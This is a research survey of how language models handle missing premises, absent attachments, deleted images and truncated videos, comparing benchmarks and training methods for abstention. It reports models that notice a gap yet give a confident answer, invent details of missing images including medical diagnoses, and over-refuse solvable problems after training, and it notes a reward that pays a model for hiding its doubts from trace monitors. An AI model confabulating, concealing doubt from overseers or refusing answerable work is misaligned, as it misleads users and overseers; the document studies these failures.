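A missing-premise problem is a solvable problem with a necessary fact removed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. How many slices are left? The problem doesn't say how many slices the pizza had, so the answer is underdetermined. It would be 12 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 3 for a pizza with 12 slices, but 8 for one with 24.

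Problems with a missing premise are useful because each has a complete version that differs in only one fact. If a model solves the complete version but also gives a number for the incomplete one, difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain the mistake. Both answers can also be graded, since the complete version has a known solution and the incomplete one calls for abstaining or asking for the missing fact.

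Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as one made by removing a fact from a problem whose facts prove exactly one answer, so that the remaining facts no longer do. They removed one number from each of a set of grade-school problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Because another sentence may imply the removed number, people then discarded the problems that could still be solved. This left 582 pairs of original and altered problems.

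### Reasoning training made abstention rarer

Several studies in 2025 found that models trained to reason were worse at this than ordinary ones. The broadest, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these questions lack a necessary fact, while others have a false premise, an unclear meaning or no known answer. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, which would reduce the pizza problem to "How many slices are left?"

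One comparison, meant to isolate the effect of reasoning training, matched two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics, where their accuracy on solvable problems had improved. Letting one of them, s1.1-32B, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 also raised accuracy but did not help it abstain, and on one set of unanswerable word problems it abstained less. The program that labeled the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but labeling errors probably don't explain a 24% drop.

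Supervised fine-tuning can reduce abstention too. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lowered abstention, but on questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning examples contained few such questions.

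Fan and colleagues measured how much models wrote as well as whether they abstained. These are some of their results on the GSM8K pairs:

| Model | Tokens, solvable problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
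| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a number was missing, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did for the complete problem, while the ordinary models wrote about the same amount. When asked only "What is the value of a?", R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. But o1 abstained more often on these pairs of problems than any other model Fan and colleagues tested, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily reduce abstention.

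GPT-4o, acting as judge, found a suspicion that the problem was unsolvable in 95.5% of R1's long traces, usually within the first few steps, but R1 abstained in only 16.5% of cases. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can recognize these problems but don't "dare" to abstain.

That conclusion is tentative, because Fan and colleagues report the suspicion rate only for unsolvable problems, and a model that doubted every problem would also score near 100%. Their word counts are better evidence that the doubt is selective. R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per reply when a number was missing and about four times otherwise, a far larger difference than in reply length. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the trace as abstentions produced more false alarms on answerable questions, especially for s1.1.

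Models can also learn this behavior from another model's replies. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on 50 of R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, the model wrote longer replies and abstained less often.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all four models abstained less after training, a loss the paper calls the hallucination tax. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

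To reverse it, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable competition problems unanswerable. The model could delete a fact, make one vague, introduce an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement with each other was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a competition problem has a unique answer.

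They then replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones. A correct solution earned 1 point, as did "I don't know" on an edited problem, and everything else earned zero. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Standard training | With 10% edited problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstained on edited competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
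| Solved GSM8K problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solved MATH-500 problems | 72% | 72% |
| Solved AMC 2023 problems | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still abstained on only 1% of the edited competition problems, but its average abstention rate rose to about 90% when the edited share was 30%. The 1% result fits the earlier point that training cannot reward abstentions a model never produces, because this model had almost never abstained.

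Editing larger shares of the training problems lowered accuracy on solvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were edited. The reward helps explain the drop. A model that cannot tell which problems are edited earns the most reward by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the share of edited problems, so at 50% it should abstain on many hard but solvable ones.

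One of Shi and colleagues' own examples also shows how little the reward checks. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. Which number did they erase? In the original problem, the integers start at 1 and the answer is 7. Without that fact, exactly four sets fit:

| Integers on the board | Number erased |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
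| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

After standard training, the model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. After training with edited problems, it rightly replied "I don't know", but it wrote in its trace that infinitely many combinations fit. The reward depended only on the phrase "I don't know", so it did not penalize the mistake. A user would have learned more from a list of the four possible answers.

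### From noticing a gap to abstaining

A model can fail on a missing-premise problem because it never notices the gap, or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu and colleagues call the difference between noticing and abstaining the detection-to-abstention gap, and use three rates to measure it:

- The detection rate is the share of unsolvable questions on which the model's reasoning recognizes that information is missing.
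- The overall abstention rate is the share on which the final reply abstains. It equals 100% minus the false certainty rate.
- Abstention given detection is the share of detected cases in which the model abstains.

Abstention given detection is the overall abstention rate divided by the detection rate. This assumes that a model never abstains without noticing the missing premise, and a manual check of 200 abstentions found no exceptions. Language models labeled the replies, and their labels matched people's about 96% of the time.

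The questions came from Fan and colleagues' problems and from four parts of AbstentionBench that cover history, mathematics, science and medical diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on R1's outputs, detected the missing premise in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, so it abstained in 41% of the cases where it detected the missing premise. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%.

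By these figures, DeepSeek more often failed to notice the gap than noticed it and answered anyway. It gave a definite answer to 81.4% of the unsolvable questions, including 54.7% where it missed the gap and 26.7% where it noticed. If it had abstained every time it noticed, it would still have abstained on less than half of the questions. Fan and colleagues reported much higher suspicion rates, probably because their questions were easier and their judge counted any passing doubt.

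Newer models still sometimes notice a problem and answer anyway. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) documents this behavior on problems whose stated facts conflict. In several cases, answers from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the solution one gets by ignoring a conflicting gauge reading. A contradiction is different from a missing fact, but repairing either one without saying so is the same kind of confabulation.

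### How Judge-Then-Solve works

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. The model must begin its reasoning trace with a short block in which it lists what the problem gives and asks for, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". In the pizza problem, it notes that two slices cannot be related to a third and a quarter without the total. If the model writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem.

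Training has two stages. In the supervised warm-up, the model learns the format from 1,091 examples, which GPT-5.2 wrote for both solvable and unsolvable problems. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, with eight replies per problem and a reward that is the sum of four parts:

- The format reward is 1 if the reply has the required structure, and 0 otherwise.
- The consistency reward is 1 if the final reply matches the verdict. A model that writes "UNANSWERABLE" and then gives a number gets 0.
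- The task reward is 1 for solving a solvable problem or abstaining on an unsolvable one, −1 for abstaining on a solvable one, and 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer. It applies only if the reply has earned the format and consistency rewards.
- The length reward lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and applies only to failures. It favors shorter replies among those that answer an unsolvable problem, and longer ones among those that fail on a solvable problem.

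A correct solution or a justified abstention therefore earns 3 points. A wrong answer with a matching verdict earns about 2, and an unnecessary abstention about 1. If u is the probability that the problem is unsolvable and p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2 + p on average and abstaining earns 1 + 2u, ignoring the length reward. For a model that solves every solvable problem, p = 1 − u, so abstaining earns more on average only when u is above two thirds.

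This reward favors answering, so it probably didn't cause the excess caution that Gu and colleagues found. The warm-up is a likelier cause, because after it alone Qwen answered only 76.8% of solvable problems, and reinforcement learning brought that back up to about 95%.

### What the verdict added

The table compares Judge-Then-Solve with the original models and three alternatives. "Prompt only" is the untrained model with an instruction to check for missing information first. "Plain reinforcement learning" uses only the task reward. "No verdict" adds a warm-up and the length reward but omits the answerability block. The last column applies the decision signal from SILICA, which is the share of solvable problems answered minus the false certainty rate.

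| | Detection | Abstention | Abstention given detection | Solvable problems answered | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-14B** | | | | | |
| Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 0.19 |
| Prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% | 0.52 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% | 0.52 |
| No verdict | 67.9% | 61.1% | 90.0% | 97.7% | 0.59 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 0.81 |
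| **Qwen3-30B** | | | | | |
| Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 0.21 |
| Prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% | 0.65 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 0.63 |
| No verdict | 78.0% | 69.2% | 88.7% | 98.4% | 0.68 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 0.67 |

With this method, DeepSeek's abstention rate rose to 88.5%, and its detection rate was 24 points higher than with plain reinforcement learning, perhaps because the model had to list what was given before it started calculating.

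Judge-Then-Solve barely raised Qwen's detection, from 69.4% with plain reinforcement learning to 72.9%. (Gu and colleagues give the plain figure as 77.8% in their text, which would make this a fall.) Detection was 72.8% with a prompt alone and 78.0% with training that left out the verdict. Judge-Then-Solve made Qwen act on almost every gap it found, but Qwen also refused more solvable problems, so its decision signal was no better than without the verdict. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

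This format also makes it easy to increase how often a model abstains after detecting a missing premise. A model that has written "UNANSWERABLE" must stop immediately, so it has little opportunity to go on and produce an answer. In almost all the remaining failures, the model did not detect the missing premise, and for Qwen this still happens on 27% of the unsolvable questions.

The training also lowered correctness on solvable problems, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. The real loss may be larger, because Gu and colleagues describe removing abstentions before judging correctness. They also report 89.0% correctness for the warmed-up Qwen, which answered only 76.8% of the problems, so that figure must exclude abstentions. If the final figures do too, DeepSeek solved about 80% of all the solvable problems (0.924 × 0.868) and Qwen about 88%.

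Gu and colleagues reply that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal. That is often true, but which does more harm overall also depends on how many questions lack a necessary fact. Compared with the original DeepSeek model, Judge-Then-Solve prevents 70 unsupported answers per 100 unsolvable questions and adds about eight refusals per 100 solvable ones. If fewer than about one question in ten is unsolvable, the unnecessary refusals it adds outnumber the unsupported answers it prevents.

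Training on problems with missing premises need not make a model worse at harder mathematics. After plain reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 86.9% of 450 competition problems within eight attempts, up from 86.4%, and DeepSeek solved 77.8%, up from 76.7%. These gains are two and five problems, so they show at most that the training did no harm. Gu and colleagues don't report this test for Judge-Then-Solve itself.

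### Rewarding or forcing an earlier stop

If models notice the gap early and then reason themselves into an answer, making them stop sooner should help. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They first gave answerable and unanswerable questions to people, and the 83 whose data they kept showed no clear difference in the time they spent on each kind. Reasoning models tended to write more on unanswerable questions, although they needed at most about a quarter of the reasoning trace to identify what was missing.

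Their reward penalizes whatever comes after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences, but only 0.63 if it continues to 40.

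The penalty is zero if no sentence mentions a gap, so a model that guesses without mentioning one earns 0.5. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then guesses earns 0.13. Correct abstention always earns more than either, but a model that guesses earns more by hiding its doubt. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not report that models learned to do this, but it is worth checking because people who monitor reasoning traces rely on seeing such doubts.

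Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reward shortened the traces by 44% and raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 15 to 18 percentage points (the paper gives two figures). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 for a simple penalty on length. But a simpler reward, for correctness and justified abstention only, also raised abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. On missing-premise problems from GSM8K, the simpler reward produced more abstention than the efficiency reward in two of the four models and about the same amount in a third. So the efficiency term saves computation, but the evidence that it improves abstention is mixed.

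Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, leave the model unchanged and interrupt it from outside. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Compare reasoning traces on solvable and unsolvable GSM8K problems to find phrases that signal missing information, such as "impossible to determine". The final list has 102 entries.
2. Run the target model on solvable problems only. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of listed phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and record the highest value in each trace.
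3. Set a threshold that few of these values exceed. With 99 traces and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 95th smallest value.
4. On a new problem, stop the model as soon as its value passes the threshold.

If new solvable problems resemble those in step 2, the chance of wrongly interrupting one is at most 5%. On four sets of mathematics problems, averaged over 12 models, the method interrupted 49% to 75% of the unsolvable problems and 3% to 6% of the solvable ones. Without it, the models abstained on at most 9% of the unsolvable problems. The method also saved 41% to 70% of the tokens spent on unsolvable problems.

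This needs no retraining, and it works with commercial models if the provider shows the full reasoning trace. It also makes direct use of doubts that a model writes but doesn't act on. It can't help when the model doesn't detect the gap, and after an interruption the system still needs another step to report to the user which fact is missing.

Prompts helped much less in this study than in Gu and colleagues' tests. Telling models to answer only if confident, or to criticize unreasonable problems, never raised abstention above 16%. The two studies used different models and questions, but the wording of the prompts may matter too, since Gu and colleagues told the model specifically to check for missing information.

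### Missing information or the look of an edited problem?

Editing a problem can leave traces. A question without its story is unusually short, and a word problem without one of its numbers may read oddly. A model could learn to abstain in response to these traces without checking whether the facts determine an answer. Early versions of SILICA had similar shortcuts.

Shi and colleagues argue against this because their models, trained only on mathematics, also learned to abstain on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable questions in their evaluation were mathematical, so a model that learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than a normal mathematics problem would also have scored close to 99% on the factual questions. Including answerable factual questions in the evaluation would have ruled this out.

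Xie and colleagues trained probes to detect missing information from a model's internal activations, using GSM8K problems and edited versions of them. The probes for two 14-billion-parameter models clearly failed to transfer to two less similar problem sets. They stopped 31% to 41% of the solvable problems in those sets, so they had evidently learned something besides missing information.

A more direct experiment, *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), changed how often a model abstains by training it on a single missing-premise problem. When the researchers restored the missing sentence and left every other word the same, the gain disappeared. Short training examples about policy decisions or diagnosis, with no numbers or mathematical terms, also taught models to abstain in mathematics and science. This is good evidence that the missing fact, rather than the example's topic or style, causes the training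 effect. It doesn't show which features of a new problem the trained model responds to.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows that models can check whether a question gives enough information to calculate an answer without checking whether that information is supported. Instead of leaving a gap, the question supplies an unsupported fact that the model can use. On GSM8K problems, four models flagged unsupported facts 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the facts were useful for the calculation than when they weren't, and committed to an answer 1.5 to 2.3 times as often. On one problem, a model noted the lack of financial information when the added premise didn't help, but used an invented price without comment.

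Madiraju accepts that using such a premise can be reasonable. If someone asks how many of Jenny's 12 slices are left, "three" is a sensible reply even if nothing else confirms the 12. But the results suggest that these models mostly check whether they have enough numbers to calculate with, and to a much lesser extent whether the evidence supports those numbers.

Better tests can make shortcuts harder. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs each unanswerable calculation, such as 84 ÷ 0, with an answerable one and varies the wording. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) offers 274 human-checked problems from mathematics, logic and everyday situations, and trains models with a reward that distinguishes five kinds of response. *Soohak* (2026) takes its unanswerable questions from rejected submissions instead of deliberately editing problems. Mathematicians submitted these research-level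 problems, and reviewers rejected them because of a flaw, such as a missing assumption. A model gets credit only if it recognizes that the question has no well-defined answer as written, and a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as wrong.

Another useful control would be a problem that seems to lack a necessary fact but is still solvable. Suppose the pizza problem never gives the number of slices but mentions that Jenny's two slices were a sixth of the pizza. The pizza must have had 12 slices, so three are left. A model that has learned to abstain whenever the total is missing would abstain here too, while one that works out what the facts imply would answer.

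## Passages, images and videos that lack the needed fact

A question can be clear even when the document, image or video that should answer it lacks the needed fact. A search may return pages on the right subject that leave out the needed detail, or an attachment may fail to upload. A model usually knows enough about the subject to produce a plausible answer anyway.

Reading comprehension researchers studied this problem early. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published SQuAD 2.0, which combined questions that a paragraph answers with questions that only look answerable. For example, a paragraph saying that a bridge opened in 1932 and was strengthened in 1950 answers "When did the bridge open?" but not "When did the bridge close?", although a model could mistake either date for the closing date. A year later, Hu and colleagues proposed a system that finds a candidate answer and then checks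 whether the paragraph supports it.

### Labeling a source as sufficient

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. It calls a context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A system can check this before answering because it doesn't need to know the correct answer. For the same reason, a passage that contains a false answer still counts as sufficient.

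The examples make the definition stricter than its formal wording suggests. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The examples nearly require that the answer be identifiable, with one exception. If one Mia in the passage plays basketball and another plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count the passage as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?", because it answers the question for either Mia. A model would still have to give both answers or ask which Mia the user means.

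The researchers labeled many examples using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with written instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the passage was right 81% of the time. A smaller model, FLAMe, reached 88%, but it processes long passages in separate pieces and labels the whole passage sufficient if any piece is, so it could miss cases where the answer depends on combining facts from two pieces.

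### Answering without enough context

Retrieved text made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without it and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is welcome because the passages answered many of the questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

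The strongest models were also right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from memory. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model could answer only by recalling the role.

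A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on two questions, but only one comes with sufficient context. With a cutoff on confidence alone, the system would have to treat both questions the same way, but with the regression it can answer one and abstain on the other. It can also answer without sufficient context if the model's confidence is high enough.

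The combination raised accuracy on answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points for some models and levels of coverage, but it didn't always help. For Google's Gemma 27B on Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. Fine-tuning on examples that ended in "I don't know" was less successful, because the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

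### Questions about deleted images

Models can answer confidently about an image that is missing, even though this should be the easiest gap to notice because there is nothing to misread. OpenAI tested this by deleting every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

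GPT-5's training explains much of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing important content from users' requests, disabling tools, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The deleted-image test closely resembles that training. The gain was much smaller on the broader AbstentionBench, where GPT-5 abstained on 53% and o3 on 44%.

The improvement on images didn't last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two later models, separating prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones:

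| | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following such instructions more strictly. That fits the 35-point difference between the two columns for GPT-5.2, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements. The rise from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is harder to interpret, because OpenAI counted deceptive responses in the first test and attempted answers in the second. Developers who need an integer can avoid part of the problem by reserving a value to mean "no image received".

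Anthropic runs a related test on prompts that refer to missing material, such as an absent attachment. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the material in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model invents inputs less often than its predecessors, but abstains less often than Mythos 5 did on factual questions without any source. A model can evidently get better at noticing a missing attachment without getting better at recognizing gaps in its own knowledge.

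Independent tests found that models invent image details much more often than OpenAI reported for GPT-5. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, including medicine, science and everyday scenes. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's 9% covered only questions about charts, so it is probably a poor guide to how often GPT-5 invents other kinds of image.

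### Diagnoses without a scan

The same behavior is more dangerous in medicine, where a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of skin, but supplied none of them. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall and often included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

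Correct answers do not show that a model used the image. On six benchmarks, four leading models without the images kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. Chance explains some of this, since a model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images would keep 50/80, or about 63%, of its accuracy by guessing. But chance can't explain the results of a text-only model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model that was given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and patterns in the benchmark must have given away many of the answers.

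GPT-5.1 also did markedly worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt proceeded as though there were one. Asadi and colleagues think the model switches to a more cautious way of answering. If so, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find clues in the text that give away the answer will miss some of them.

### Evidence that is damaged or contradictory

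A partly hidden image or a document with a missing page is a subtler test. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, published in April 2026, includes two such benchmarks. Abstain-MMMU has 553 science and engineering questions with images, 253 of them unanswerable. Abstain-MMLongBench-Doc has 1,526 questions about long documents, 689 of them unanswerable.

The researchers made the unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones in 22 ways. They first determined what each question depended on, so that they blacked out part of an image only if the answer required it. In documents, they hid pages, distorted tables, added contradictory captions, or asked about years that the document didn't cover. Two models then checked each altered question. If both still gave a justified answer, the researchers discarded the question, and if the two disagreed, a person reviewed it. This removes failed edits, but it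 could also remove unanswerable questions that fool both models, making the benchmarks easier than they should be.

The table compares three ways of running each model. The warning described consequences for wrong answers. The checker was a second copy of the model that could replace an answer with "I don't know". Each pair of percentages shows the share of answerable questions the model got right, then the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on. The signal columns show the decision signal, calculated from the published rates.

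| | Images | Signal | Documents | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% / 1% | 0.01 | 67% / 17% | 0.15 |
| with warning | 60% / 42% | 0.37 | 65% / 71% | 0.62 |
| with checker | 38% / 83% | 0.33 | 46% / 85% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 5% | 0.04 | 63% / 2% | 0.02 |
| with warning | 62% / 37% | 0.26 | 61% / 54% | 0.47 |
| with checker | 54% / 62% | 0.40 | 56% / 69% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% / 4% | 0.03 | 58% / 4% | 0.03 |
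| with warning | 47% / 18% | 0.16 | 60% / 38% | 0.31 |
| with checker | 36% / 56% | 0.28 | 45% / 64% | 0.33 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never abstained on the image questions. The warning helped a great deal and reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models could detect many of the gaps but didn't act on them by default. The checker led to the most abstention, but for Claude this was largely because the checker rejected answers indiscriminately, and Claude's decision signal was lower than with the warning. GPT-5 and Qwen benefited from a checker on the image questions. Allowing up to three rounds of revision was not consistently better than a single check.

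The kind of gap mattered too. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 86% of the document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but on only 38% of those where they had added a contradiction. On the image questions, it abstained on 79% when they had rewritten the question to ask for unavailable information, but on 26% when they had masked or cropped the image. Models tend to notice when something is plainly absent, but if some of the evidence remains, they try to reconstruct the rest.

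### Videos that stop too soon

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to make matched pairs of videos. The first video in each pair shows everything needed to answer the question, and the second does not. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall in the second video hides the outcome, such as where a ball ends up. In 500 others, the second video stops before the outcome of a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling or a ball bouncing through a field of pegs. The simulator follows fixed laws, but differences too small to see in the frames lead to different outcomes, so the video is compatible with several.

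Another 702 pairs, which bring the total to 1,404, keep the complete video and change the question instead. Some of the new questions are about details that no viewer could observe. Others contain a false premise, such as a reference to a ball of a color that isn't there. The right reply to those is a correction, as with the question about six oranges, but the benchmark counts it as abstention.

The main score is

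PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention rate)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions the model gets right, and the false abstention rate is the share of them on which it abstains. The difference inside the brackets is another form of the decision signal, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. GPT-5 Pro got 72% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 0.7% of them. It abstained on 18% of the unanswerable questions, so its score is 0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007) ≈ 0.125.

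Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models. Some of their results follow, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient:

| | Abstained on unanswerable | PECS | Abstained, with instruction | PECS, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 0.246 | 66% | 0.441 |
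| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 0.197 | 86% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 29% | 0.180 | 74% | 0.446 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 0.018 | 34% | 0.224 |

No model scored above 0.292 with the ordinary prompt. The instruction helped most models considerably, with little loss of accuracy, though it made the small Gemma model abstain on 26% of the answerable questions. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the models can often detect when evidence is missing but don't report it, and they cite the models' activations in support.

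Some models rarely noticed that a video had stopped too soon, which isn't apparent from their overall scores. In a separate run, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 0.4% of the chaotic videos that ended early, but on 24% of the flawed questions about complete versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 25% and 70%, respectively. A model can often spot a false premise from the words alone, but to recognize an early ending, it must work out that the visible motion doesn't determine the result. The abstention rates for flawed videos and flawed questions were much closer when a wall hid the outcome.

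Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across the four types of pair, but Qwen3-VL's reasoning version abstained less often than its ordinary version. Yet 24% of the Qwen3-VL reasoning traces that ended in confabulation contained expressions of doubt.

The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better. The rebound from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 on deleted images is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

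### When background knowledge may fill the gap

Abstaining whenever a source lacks the answer would make an assistant less useful. If someone asks for the boiling point of acetone and the retrieved page doesn't give it, the model should answer "about 56 °C" and mention that the figure isn't from the page. The user is asking about acetone, and the page was only a means of finding the answer.

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice it requires, but the relevant page is missing. The model may know that one month is common, but leases differ, so it can't tell what this one requires. The missing X-ray is similar, because a model can use medical knowledge to work out which diseases are common but not which one this patient has. The model should use background knowledge to complete an answer only if that knowledge settles the user's question. Otherwise it can at most guess, and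 it should label the guess as one.

The distinction isn't always clear, because understanding a source also takes background knowledge. The passage about Ali is sufficient only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to Marseille. Joren and colleagues do not allow a similar inference from "Bob's mother was born in New York" to Bob's birthplace. Both inferences use outside knowledge, but only the first leaves no realistic alternative.

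A grader who checks only the final answer can't tell whether the model knew it or made it up, since a model may guess a diagnosis correctly without an image. To help tell the difference, the grader can ask the question again without the source. If the model reliably gives the same correct answer, it probably knew the fact already. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares replies given with and without the image to label those that appear to rely on the image but may not. The label is only indirect evidence, because a model may examine an image carefully and find that it confirms what the model would have guessed.

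Changing the source gives stronger evidence of whether the model uses it. If the grader replaces a normal X-ray with one that shows a fracture and the diagnosis stays the same, the model is not using the image properly. Invented material also helps, because a model can't have memorized the outcome of a newly simulated video.

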